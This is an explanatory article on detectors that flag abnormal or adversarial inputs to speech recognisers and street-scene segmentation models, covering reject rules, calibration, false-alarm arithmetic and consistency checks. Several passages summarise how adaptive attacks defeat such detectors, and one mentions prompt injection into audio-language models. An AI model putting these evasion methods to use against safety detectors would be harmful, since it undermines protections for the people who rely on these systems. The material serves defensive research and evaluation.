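# Detectors that let perception models refuse or escalate abnormal sensor inputs

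## How a detector decides when a perception model should not be trusted

A perception model is a learned model that turns raw sensor data into labels, positions or text. A speech recogniser turns a recording into words. An object-detection model draws labelled boxes around the cars and people in a camera image, and a segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as "road" or "sky". Nearly all perception models are neural networks, which are programs trained by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Driverless cars, drones and surgical robots act on the outputs of these models.

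A perception model returns an answer for every input, even a frame of pure static, and engineers cannot know in advance which answers will be wrong. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), this is largely because people build the models from examples instead of a written specification and cannot test every image a camera might deliver. So engineers add a detector, a second component that scores each input, or the model's output on it, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

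### What can be wrong with an input

Some anomalous inputs come from problems with the sensor, such as dead or shifted pixels, noise, or water on the lens. Others come from changed conditions that the training examples did not cover, such as snow, fog or dusk. In both cases the scene still contains only things the model has labels for, and an engineer can often help by filtering out the noise or switching to a backup sensor.

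Unfamiliar objects are harder to handle. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the segmentation model's training data had no "dog" class. Every label the model can give those pixels is wrong, so the response to the alarm cannot rely on a better guess from the same model. An in-between case is a familiar object in an unfamiliar state, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when all the training pictures date from summer. Removing noise from the image would not help the model recognize the truck.

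An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model err. The alteration can be physical, such as black lines painted on a road, which researchers have shown can pass for lane markings. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the detector to try to fool it and the model at once. This concern predates modern neural networks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) predicted that attackers would target computer intrusion detection systems themselves as more of them came into use. An adaptive attacker looks for the detector's weak points, so good results against fog, or against an attacker unaware of the detector, are no evidence of how it will perform against an adaptive attack.

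Models make mistakes on ordinary inputs and sometimes handle unfamiliar ones correctly, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting likely errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) stresses this distinction.

### Where the detector sits, and what follows an alarm

A detector can check the input before it reaches the perception model. The simplest kind compares brightness, noise and similar statistics with those of the training images. A more complex kind uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well, so a large rebuilding error is a sign that an image is abnormal. Both kinds work with any perception model, but they use no information about which inputs a particular model gets wrong.

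A detector can instead monitor the model's internal activity. A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, and a detector can store which units switched on for the training examples and flag patterns that never occurred among them. The layers hold a lot of information, but someone has to choose which one to monitor. Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on this choice, since the best layer and method vary between data sets.

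The last place a detector can monitor is the model's output. It may look at the model's confidence in its answer or check successive answers against each other. It may also run several models and measure how far they disagree, or run one model on slightly altered copies of the input, but both methods multiply the computing needed for every frame. A related approach adds a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner whose distance readings should fit the road shape that the camera model estimates. Claims for any of these methods need some caution, because Ferreira and colleagues point to a benchmark in which several detectors did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

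After an alarm, the system can refuse, by withholding the prediction or declining to act on it; fall back to a simpler behaviour, such as braking to a stop; or escalate, by passing the input to a slower model, another sensor or a person. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes the usual purpose of an alarm in a robot as handing control to a less capable but safe system, or to a human operator. This is hard to do in practice. A simple controller still has to know where things are, and often only the learned model can supply that. Handing over to a human driver is dangerous when there is only a second to react, and an emergency stop is dangerous on a motorway. How readily a detector should raise the alarm therefore depends on the response it triggers. An unnecessary query to a second sensor takes milliseconds, while an unnecessary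 stop in fast traffic can cause a crash.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the arithmetic of that choice decades ago, most fully in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a refusal costs d. The model assigns a probability to each class it knows, and the highest of these is p. If the system accepts the top answer, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs 1 − p on average. Refusing costs d for certain. Refusing is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than d, which is to say:

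refuse when p < 1 − d.

If an error is 20 times as bad as a refusal, d is 1/20, or 0.05, and the system should refuse whenever the highest class probability is below 95%. If an error is only five times as bad, d is 0.2 and the threshold drops to 80%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that with two classes d must be below 0.5, because random guessing has an average loss of 0.5 and refusing would never be worthwhile at a higher d. The rule does not need exact probabilities everywhere, only estimates that fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which d is 0.2 and the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

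Neural networks are often more confident than they are accurate. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer one on the same images. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a refusal as a loss of 0.05, so the detector accepts answers above 95% confidence. If the network is right on only 85% of the frames it marks at 97%, the detector accepts them all, at an average loss of 0.15 per frame, three times the loss from refusing them.

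Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image models are underconfident on familiar images, which leads a detector to refuse inputs the model would have handled correctly. For one of them, ConvNeXt, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.4 percentage points. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a single constant, fitted after training, cut the gap to 1.6 points. Corrupting the images raised confidence relative to accuracy across the models they compared, and for a model called EVA, corrections fitted on clean images did more harm than good at the two heaviest levels of corruption. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models adapted from large general-purpose networks were consistently better calibrated than models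 trained from scratch, but methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often worsened it on familiar data. The same 95% confidence threshold can therefore produce very different error rates in clear weather and in fog.

Better calibration would not help with the dog in the road either, because the model divides all of its probability among the classes it was trained on and leaves none for "something else". Chow's rule addresses uncertainty about which of those classes is correct, but it does not test whether the input belongs to any of them.

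Some methods depend less on having true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* confirms that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which measures how unusual the new input would look beside past examples under each candidate label and discards the labels that make it look too unusual. With two classes, the system answers only if exactly one label remains. The method has a proven error rate for any model, but the proof assumes that the examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. Frames from a moving camera violate this assumption, and so does a frame from a camera that has just broken, because it does not resemble the past examples.

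### Measuring a detector

The alternative is to stop treating the score as a probability and require only that it tend to be higher for anomalous inputs than for normal ones. The engineer then chooses a threshold by measuring two rates on test data. The detection rate is the share of anomalous inputs that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a threshold low enough to flag every input catches every anomaly but makes the detector useless.

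Because the two figures move together, researchers often report the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The AUC is useful for comparing methods, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that are too impractical to use. Researchers also commonly report the detection rate when 95% of normal inputs pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. Whether 5% is tolerable depends on how many inputs arrive and how rare the anomalous ones are.

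Take a camera that delivers 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, and it produces 360 false alarms an hour, one every ten seconds. Now suppose that 1 frame in 100,000 is truly anomalous and that the detector catches 99% of those. Among 100,000 frames there will be about 1 real alarm and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. In general, if a share q of frames is anomalous, the detection rate is D and the false-alarm rate is F, the share of alarms that are real is

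qD / (qD + (1 − q)F).

With q this small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing. Only the false-alarm rate makes a difference, and it has to fall a very long way:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 1% | 360 | about 1 in 1,000 |
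| 0.1% | 36 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | about 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | about 1 in 2 |

Axelsson made the same calculation for computer break-ins, using a hypothetical site that logged a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% at 1 in 1,000. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms long before the share of real ones fell that low. Axelsson also noted that security specialists have long seen this problem with ordinary electronic alarms, and that the best time to get past one is during the day, when staff used to false alarms are more likely to be lax.

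The camera figures are somewhat too pessimistic. A low sun can trigger alarms on fifty consecutive frames, but these amount to a single nuisance, and a system can pool evidence from several frames before it acts. The 1-in-100,000 figure is also only an assumption, and nobody knows the true rate for a new road or city. Still, the order of magnitude is hard to dispute. A detector that judges each frame in isolation needs an extremely low false-alarm rate to be useful, which is a good reason to look for evidence beyond the single frame.

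### What neighbouring readings add

Sensors deliver a stream of readings from a world that changes smoothly and obeys physics, so a detector can check whether neighbouring readings are consistent with each other. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 3 metres between two frames taken a tenth of a second apart. If the model places it 20 metres further on in the second frame, something has gone wrong, even if each frame looks unremarkable on its own and the model is 99% confident in both. The detector can do this without a human supplying the right answer while the machine is running.

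Temporal consistency is agreement between a model's outputs at one moment and at the moments around it. *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos* (2019) states the premise that nearby frames should contain the same objects in nearby places. Its method uses a tracker to carry each detected object forward to other frames, then compares the result with the object-detection model's output there to estimate where the model erred. Flickering detections are the simplest symptom of error, since real objects do not keep vanishing and reappearing from one frame to the next. Spatial consistency is the same kind of agreement across overlapping regions or different viewpoints. For example, a model should detect the same pedestrian in images from two side-by-side cameras, and it should assign the same labels to the area shared by two crops of one image.

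A model can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it overlooks the same cyclist in every frame. Disagreement is not proof of an error either, because the check itself can be at fault. Many checks on video rely on optical flow, an estimate of how each patch of the image moves between frames. When one object passes in front of another, the hidden patch has no counterpart in the next frame, so the estimate breaks down there. *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation* (2021) gives this as a reason why such checks can understate how consistent a model's output is. To pass a consistency check, an attacker has to keep a falsehood consistent across many readings rather than falsify just one. That should usually be harder, but how much harder depends on the check, and an adaptive attacker will aim for that consistency.

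### Choosing the constraint

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), which deals mainly with model-generated video, treats changing smoothly and obeying physics as separate requirements. If an object leaves the picture and returns as a different object, the frames can still change smoothly, though no real events could have produced them. A hard cut in a film breaks smoothness without breaking any law of nature, so a smoothness check would raise a false alarm at every cut in edited footage. A camera bolted to a car produces no cuts, so a sudden jump in its footage does point to a fault or an attack.

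Determining which situation applies requires knowledge of the application. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a robot platform in a factory that must not hit people. Engineers can write this requirement as a rule that compares the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. In a road car, the same rule would trigger braking for everything the laser detects, because laser readings alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow a little. Raw camera pixels do not help either, since nobody can write a rule about collisions in terms of pixel values. The check therefore has to work on the perception model's outputs, and its author has to know what sensible outputs look like.

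Sometimes that knowledge is very specific. On a production line, parts arrive at regular intervals, so a detector can learn where a part should be at each moment and discard a box that appears somewhere else. This check would be useless on a street. Ferreira and colleagues rate methods built on domain knowledge as notably effective where they fit, but each new task needs its own design and considerable expert effort, and such methods seem to raise more false alarms than general ones. One likely reason is that rules about normal behaviour also flag rare but real behaviour. For example, a car struck from the side lurches sideways in a way that cars normally never do, and a limit tight enough to catch every faked movement may flag that one too.

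## Speech recognition: comparing part of a recording with the whole

A voice assistant acts on whatever text its speech recogniser produces. To make adversarial audio, an attacker adds faint noise to a recording so that the recogniser outputs a phrase the attacker chose, while people still hear the original words. By 2018 researchers could do this for almost any phrase on DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser. A filter that looks for strange text does not stop this attack, because the attacker can choose an ordinary command.

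*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented an early detector that used temporal consistency against adversarial audio. It looked for signs of the attack in how the transcript builds up over time. The detector is now of historical interest and is unreliable against an attacker who knows about it. But the idea is easy to follow, and two later teams re-tested it, so its strengths and weaknesses are unusually clear.

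### How the check works

The words in the first half of a recording come from the sounds in the first half. The second half gives the recogniser more context but should not change those words much, just as a segmentation model should label a patch of street the same way in two overlapping crops. Adversarial noise does not have this property automatically. The attacker tunes it until the recording as a whole yields the target phrase, and what the first half yields on its own is left to chance. The detector exploits this in four steps:

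1. Transcribe the first part of the recording, usually half.
2. Transcribe the whole recording.
3. Cut the second transcript to the length of the first.
4. Measure how much the two differ, and raise an alarm if the difference is above a threshold.

The measure is the word error rate, which engineers normally use to grade a recogniser against a correct transcript. If S words differ, D are missing and I are extra, and the reference text has N words, the rate is

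(S + D + I) / N.

The character error rate counts errors in letters and spaces instead of words. The detector uses the shortened transcript of the whole recording as the reference, so it doesn't need a correct transcript of what the speaker said.

One of the normal clips has the transcript "then good bye said the rats and they went home". From the first half of the clip alone, DeepSpeech produced "then good bye said the raps". The detector compares these six words with the first six words of the full transcript and finds one substitution, so the word error rate is 1/6, or about 17%. The character error rate is 1/27, or under 4%. The error is in the last word, probably because the cut clipped the end of it.

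Noise added to another clip made DeepSpeech output "this is an adversarial example". The first half of that clip gave "thes on adequate". The detector compares these three words with "this is an", and all three are wrong, for a word error rate of 100%. By characters, it compares 16 characters with "this is an adver" and needs 10 changes, a rate of 62.5%. The character rate is lower because some letters happen to match. Two other target phrases gave equally poor agreement:

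| Clip | First half on its own | Whole transcript, cut to match | Words that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | then good bye said the raps | then good bye said the rats | 1 of 6 |
| Attacked, short phrase | he is | hey google | 2 of 2 |
| Attacked, medium phrase | thes on adequate | this is an | 3 of 3 |
| Attacked, long phrase | he goes cancer | hey google please | 3 of 3 |

Any threshold between 17% and 100% would sort these four clips correctly, but they were picked as illustrations, and real recordings overlap much more.

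### Results when the attacker does not know about the check

For the main test, Yang and colleagues took 50 clips from each of two public collections, LibriSpeech (audiobook readings) and Common Voice (sentences recorded by volunteers). The clips averaged about four seconds. The detector used the word error rate to separate attacked clips from normal ones, with an AUC of 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice. A small neural network that they trained to tell the two kinds of clip apart directly had AUCs of only 0.645 and 0.712.

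With about 50 clips of each kind, luck could shift an AUC near 0.93 by roughly ±0.05. The difference between the two collections is therefore not evidence of a real difference in performance, and much of the improvement to 0.969 from using the first four fifths of each clip and counting characters could also be luck. The lead over the trained network is too big to be luck, but that network has only one layer and is not a strong competitor.

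The check also flagged all 25 songs in which other researchers had hidden voice commands. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary songs, which matters because a recogniser may well transcribe half a song differently from the whole even when nobody has tampered with it.

They left out a third collection, made up of one-second commands such as "yes", "left" and "stop", because a single short word has no obvious temporal structure to check. Half of "stop", for example, is not a word. This is a serious gap in practice because many of the things people say to machines are that short.

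Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, re-tested the check on seven newer recognisers in English, German, Italian and Mandarin. Against attacks meant to produce a specific phrase, its average AUC was 0.953 when the normal speech was clean and 0.933 when it was noisy. The original result was therefore not specific to DeepSpeech or English. Results ranged from 0.856 on an Italian recogniser to 0.994 on a Mandarin one.

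The check did much worse when the attacker wanted to garble the transcript rather than produce a target phrase. For three such attacks, the average AUC was between 0.55 and 0.78. One of the three changed relatively few words, so there was little for a detector to find. Noise that garbles speech evenly throughout may also garble the first half in much the same way whether or not the second half follows, so the two transcripts of the first half would agree.

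Pizarro and colleagues also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which they chose to keep false alarms to about 1% where possible, but the check raised false alarms on about 3% of normal clips. Its accuracy was 86.7% over equal numbers of normal and attacked clips, which implies that it caught about three quarters of the attacks. In a household that gives 30 commands a day, a 3% false-alarm rate means roughly one needless refusal a day, while a real attack may never come. People might put up with that if the assistant only asked them to repeat themselves, but they would be less patient if it locked the account.

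### Cleaning the audio, and what it does to normal speech

Another defence is to remove adversarial noise before the audio reaches the recogniser. Yang and colleagues tried this with an autoencoder, hoping that the audio it reconstructed would leave out the noise. Similar networks had worked well on images when the attacker did not know they were in use.

On speech, the autoencoder did more harm than good. It raised the word error rate on normal Common Voice clips from 27.5% to 57.6%. On attacked clips, it lowered the error rate, measured against what the speaker really said, only from 95.9% to 76.5%, so the transcripts were still mostly wrong.

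Smoothing the waveform, a gentler form of cleaning, left the error rate on normal Common Voice speech almost unchanged, at 27.0%, and lowered the rate on attacked clips to 73.6%. But attacks designed to withstand the cleaning succeeded 96% of the time on Common Voice and 98% on LibriSpeech.

The half-clip check never alters the audio, so a normal recording that passes gets the same transcript it would get without the detector. The drawbacks for normal users are false alarms and the computing needed to transcribe part of each recording a second time.

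Later detectors combine the two approaches by cleaning a copy of the audio and comparing its transcript with the original's. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues cleaned the copy with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic data. Their data set had 900 normal and 900 attacked clips, more than most. The detector caught 94% to 98% of the attacks, depending on clip length, but also raised false alarms on 19% to 24% of the normal clips.

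Cleaning a recording with the diffusion model also damages speech. At the detector's setting, it lowered DeepSpeech's character accuracy on medium-length normal clips from 86% to 67%. Using the model as a filter would therefore give users worse transcripts. With a detector, users keep the original transcript, but the cleaned copy's transcript often differs from it, and the detector flags about one normal sentence in five. The check is also slow, taking 8.4 seconds on a laptop for a clip of six to seven seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the recogniser alone.

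### Attackers who know about the check

Yang and colleagues wrote that their detector resisted the adaptive attacks they tried. In one, they altered only the part of the recording that the detector transcribes separately, which worked on 2% of clips. In another, they altered the two parts independently and joined them, but the joined recording no longer produced the target phrase. They took these results as further evidence that temporal dependency protects speech.

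A third attack, which took both of the detector's transcripts into account, did much better. When attacker and defender split the recording at the same point, the AUC fell to 0.607, and counting characters instead of words lowered it to 0.518, close to guessing. The authors responded by hiding the split point from the attacker. When the attacker prepared for a split at one half and the defender used two thirds, the AUC rose to 0.957. The authors also had the defender pick a random split point for each recording. Across several versions of the attack against this random split, the AUC by words ranged from 0.734 to 0.889, which they called robust.

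That conclusion was too generous, because at 0.734 the detector rates a normal clip as more suspicious than an attacked one in over a quarter of random pairs, and the test covered only attacks its own designers had devised. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated the detector and defeated it every time, according to *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021).

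### Why the original tests were not enough

Yang and colleagues had run adaptive attacks on their defence before publishing it, as had most of the others whose work Tramèr and colleagues examined, but these tests were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, most of them for images, and got past all 13. The share of defence papers with an adaptive test had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

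Tramèr and colleagues fault the way researchers ran adaptive tests, and they needed no new attack techniques to show the problem. Many papers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that succeeded for Tramèr and colleagues were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, but each required careful study of the particular defence. They therefore argue that adaptive testing cannot be automated or replaced by a standard set of attacks.

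An attack success rate of 2% can result from either a strong detector or a poor attack. The detector's designers are badly placed to tell which, because they want it to work and have usually fixed every weakness they could think of. A low success rate is more convincing evidence of a strong detector when outsiders have tried to defeat it, and when the same attack clearly works with the detector switched off.

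It also helps to test the detector with progressively looser limits on the attacker until it fails. An audio detector must eventually fail, because an attacker who can make any sound can play a clear recording of someone saying the command. The half-clip check would correctly pass that recording, because the recogniser has transcribed it accurately. Consistency checks on speech can only detect hidden commands, not whether a speaker has permission to give a command. A useful test result therefore includes how loud the noise had to be to defeat the detector.

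Temporal consistency may still be useful. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated may have merit in another form, but that anyone who claims so needs to support it with a strong adaptive test. The correction has spread slowly. Four years after the re-evaluation, Kühne and colleagues still described detectors that use dependencies between neighbouring sounds as state of the art against strong adaptive attacks.

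*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) reports the same problem with cleaning audio using neural codecs, which are networks that compress sound into a short code and rebuild it. One of the two recognisers tested was Whisper, a much newer system than DeepSpeech. At a medium noise level, an attack raised Whisper's word error rate from about 5% to 77%. With a codec in place, the error rate was only about 7% under a standard adaptive attack at the same noise level. A second attack, better suited to how codecs work, caused substantially more errors at many codec settings and changed which settings looked best. Testing with only the standard attack would have made the defence look stronger than it was and led to a setting being recommended on the basis of a weak attack.

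### Later audio detectors

Most later detectors still compare two transcripts, but they alter the recording instead of cutting it. The assumption is that adversarial noise is fragile, so a small change to the audio should disrupt the attacker's phrase without affecting how ordinary speech is transcribed. Hussain and colleagues tested five such changes on DeepSpeech, using 100 Common Voice clips. They then designed adaptive attacks against each one, at first limiting the noise to about 1.5% of the largest value the audio format can hold.

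| Change to the audio | AUC, attacker unaware | AUC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the sampling rate, then restore it | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Round each sample to 6 bits | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Reduce very high and very low frequencies | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Rebuild the sound from features that matter to human hearing | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Rebuild the sound from a model of the vocal tract | 1.00 | 0.94 |

An AUC of 0.11 is worse than guessing. The adaptive attack made the two transcripts of an attacked clip agree better than those of a normal clip, so the detector usually rated attacked clips as more normal than normal ones. The middle column alone does not show that performance would drop sharply for three of the five methods.

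The two methods that held up discard most of the fine detail in the sound and keep what a listener needs to understand speech. Noise has to alter that part of the signal to survive, which makes it harder to hide. When Hussain and colleagues allowed louder noise, they defeated both methods, but the noise peaked at more than 25 times the level that fools an unprotected DeepSpeech, and people could hear it clearly. This helps more when somebody is in the room to notice than when a device is listening in an empty house. The designers of the defence again devised the attacks themselves, so the 0.97 should be read with some of the caution that applies to Yang and colleagues' results.

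These detectors are fast enough to use. The slowest of the five changes to the audio took 0.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for a DeepSpeech transcription, and a system can transcribe the original and changed versions at the same time. For public-facing products, Hussain and colleagues recommend the method based on human hearing because it caught more adaptive attacks than the others at very low false-alarm rates.

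A detector can also work without a second transcript. At each moment, a recogniser assigns a probability to every letter or word fragment that might come next. Pizarro and colleagues built DistriBlock, which measures the uncertainty in those probabilities. Its average AUC was about 0.99 with clean normal speech and up to 0.97 with noisy speech, and it added about 20 milliseconds per clip. Some of the measures they tried compare the probabilities at one moment with those at the next, a very small-scale test of temporal consistency. Those did worse overall than measures that calculate uncertainty at each moment separately and average it over the clip.

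Attackers who knew about DistriBlock could easily get past it. Its accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, depending on the version, compared with 50% for guessing. As with the hearing-based method, the attack needed much louder noise. Pizarro and colleagues therefore added a second check, which filters out noise and compares the transcripts from before and after filtering. It separated the louder attacks from clean speech with an average accuracy of about 88% to 97%, depending on the version. However, these attacks targeted only the first check, so an attack on both could do better.

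Speaker verification, which banks and cars can use to check who is speaking, faces the same kind of noise. For *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) assembled 628,000 attacked samples, about 800 hours in all, aimed at eight verification models. They played some of the samples through loudspeakers and recorded them again. The usual detector cleans the recording and checks whether the system's voice-match score changes. According to Wang and colleagues, such detectors are often designed on the assumption that the attacker targeted the same model the detector uses, and they do noticeably worse on recordings unlike those they were developed on.

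Their own detector learns only from genuine speech and flags whatever does not resemble it, so it needs no examples of attacks. It had an AUC of 0.95 and an equal error rate of 11.2%, meaning that at one threshold it misses 11.2% of attacks and flags 11.2% of genuine recordings. At that threshold, a phone bank with 10,000 honest callers a day would get 1,120 false alarms. The bank could flag fewer callers and miss more attacks, or ask flagged callers a security question. At that volume, only a quick and cheap follow-up is practical.

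Newer assistants often use audio-language models, which take in speech and respond to it directly, so there may be no transcript to compare. A detector can instead monitor the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the output. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) is mainly about attacks but also tests such a detector. The detector did worse against an attacker who knew about it. In that case, it caught 69% of attacks, and 90% of its alarms were real.

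## Street scenes: comparing overlapping patches and neighbouring frames

A semantic segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image, can help a driverless car work out where the road is clear. Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs, has 19 labels, such as road, car, person and sky.

A single grey pixel could belong to a road, a wall or the side of a van, so the model needs the surrounding image to label it. Newer networks use more of the image than older ones, which makes them more accurate but gives an attacker more places to interfere. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) added faint noise to street images, at least 100 pixels away from any car, pedestrian or other moving object, to make the networks label the moving objects' pixels as the nearest background. This worked on at most 2% of those pixels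 in FCN, an older network that uses little context, and on about 65% in PSANet, which uses a lot.

A model's reliance on context can also reveal an attack. The attacker tunes the noise for the whole image, so cropping the image, which changes the context available to the model, may change the attacker's false labels. The labels of a normal street should mostly stay the same. The half-clip check on speech applies the same reasoning to time instead of space.

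### The patch check

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, began by testing that premise. They segmented many random patches containing the same pixel and recorded how often each label came up. If a share V_j of the patches gave the pixel label j, its entropy is

H = −Σ V_j log V_j,

which is 0 when all the patches agree and grows as they split. On normal images, the entropy was high mainly along the edges of objects, where labelling is hard anyway. Attacked images had higher entropy.

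The detector compares patches two at a time:

1. Choose a random square patch, 512 pixels wide, and a second one shifted by between 32 and 64 pixels both across and down.
2. Segment each patch separately, as if it were a complete image.
3. Measure how well the two sets of labels agree where the patches overlap.
4. Repeat this for K pairs of patches, with K between 1 and 50, and average the results.
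5. Raise an alarm if the average is below the lowest value found on a set of normal images.

The shift is small, so the two patches share roughly 77% to 88% of their area. The measure of agreement is the mean intersection over union. For each label, the detector counts the pixels that have that label in both patches and divides by the number that have it in at least one. It then averages over the labels. If n_ij is the number of pixels with label i in the first patch and label j in the second, the score for label i is

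n_ii / (Σ_j n_ij + Σ_j n_ji − n_ii).

Take an overlap of only 16 pixels, with two labels:

| | Second patch: road | Second patch: car |
|---|---|---|
| First patch: road | 9 | 1 |
| First patch: car | 0 | 6 |

Ten pixels are labelled "road" in at least one patch, and 9 of those are labelled "road" in both, so road scores 9/10. Car scores 6/7, and the mean is about 0.88. If an attack leaves 4 pixels that are road in both patches, 4 that are car in both, 4 that are road only in the first and 4 that are road only in the second, each label scores 4/12. The mean falls to 0.33, although the patches still agree on half the pixels. The mean weights all labels equally, so a small pedestrian counts as much as a road that fills half the picture.

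### Results on driving images

Xiao and colleagues attacked two segmentation networks, DRN and DLA, on 500 Cityscapes images, using two established methods, DAG and Houdini. The attacks turned the label map into a picture of Hello Kitty or a single solid colour, which shows how much control an attacker can have. With one pair of patches, the detector's AUC against Houdini was between 0.92 and 0.97. With five or more pairs, it was about 1.00 for both networks and both attacks.

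They then tried an adaptive attack. At every step of tuning the noise, the attacker drew K random patches and pushed the model's predictions for both the whole image and each patch towards the false labels. The attack ran for about 300 steps, three times the usual number, and kept the noise from becoming plainly visible. On Cityscapes the AUC stayed near 1.00.

A simpler check did not survive the same treatment. It blurs a copy of the image and compares the copy's labels with the original's. The difference is clearest on BDD100K, a collection of driving footage, where one attack made every image come out as a real street with no cars on it. These are the results for DRN against Houdini:

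| Check | AUC, attacker unaware | AUC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Medium blur | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Heavy blur | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 pair of patches | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 5 pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 pairs | 1.00 | 0.99 |

An attacker who knows about the blur can tune the noise so that both the blurred and unblurred images produce the false labels. The patch check lost very little detection performance by comparison. Its lowest AUC with 50 pairs was 0.93, for DLA on the same collection.

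The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, so an AUC near 1.00 does not determine it. If the threshold is the lowest score from a set of normal images, none of those images will cause a false alarm, but a new normal image sometimes will. With 500 images in the set, a new one from the same source has a 1 in 501 chance of scoring lower than all of them. For a camera that delivers 10 frames a second, this means about 72 false alarms an hour. For BDD100K, Xiao and colleagues chose a threshold that passed at least 95% of normal images, so the false-alarm rate there could be as high as 5%.

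Like the half-clip check, this one leaves normal inputs unaltered. Apart from false alarms, its main drawback is the extra computation. Fifty pairs make 100 patches, which together contain 12.5 times as many pixels as a full 2,048 by 1,024 Cityscapes image. Five pairs did almost as well on these tests and need only about 1.25 times the work of segmenting the image once, so there is little reason to use fifty.

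### Does randomness protect the check?

Xiao and colleagues attribute the check's resistance to its random choice of patches. An attacker cannot know which pairs the detector will draw, and the settings above allow more than 600 million different pairs on a full-size Cityscapes image.

That number overstates how hard the attack is. Two patches a few pixels apart contain almost the same picture, so noise that works on one will probably work on the other. The attacker also only needs to raise the average agreement above the threshold, not beat every pair. The speech detector used a random split point for the same purpose, and outsiders later defeated it.

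Two groups have re-tested the patch check on other networks. In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) used the DAG and Houdini attacks against Bayesian SegNet and PSP Net, and found that the check achieved AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00. The original result therefore holds for other networks, at least when an attacker who is unaware of the check alters the whole image.

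Nakka and Salzmann included attacks that change only part of the image or target only some of the objects in it. Their results for the patch check, across four networks, were much worse:

| What the attacker alters | Pixels mislabelled | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 82–92% | 0.89–1.00 |
| One fixed rectangle in the centre | 4–60% | 0.65–0.71 |
| Background only, to hide moving objects | 12–14% | 0.57–0.61 |
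| A few small areas of background, to hide moving objects | 2–43% | 0.50–0.59 |

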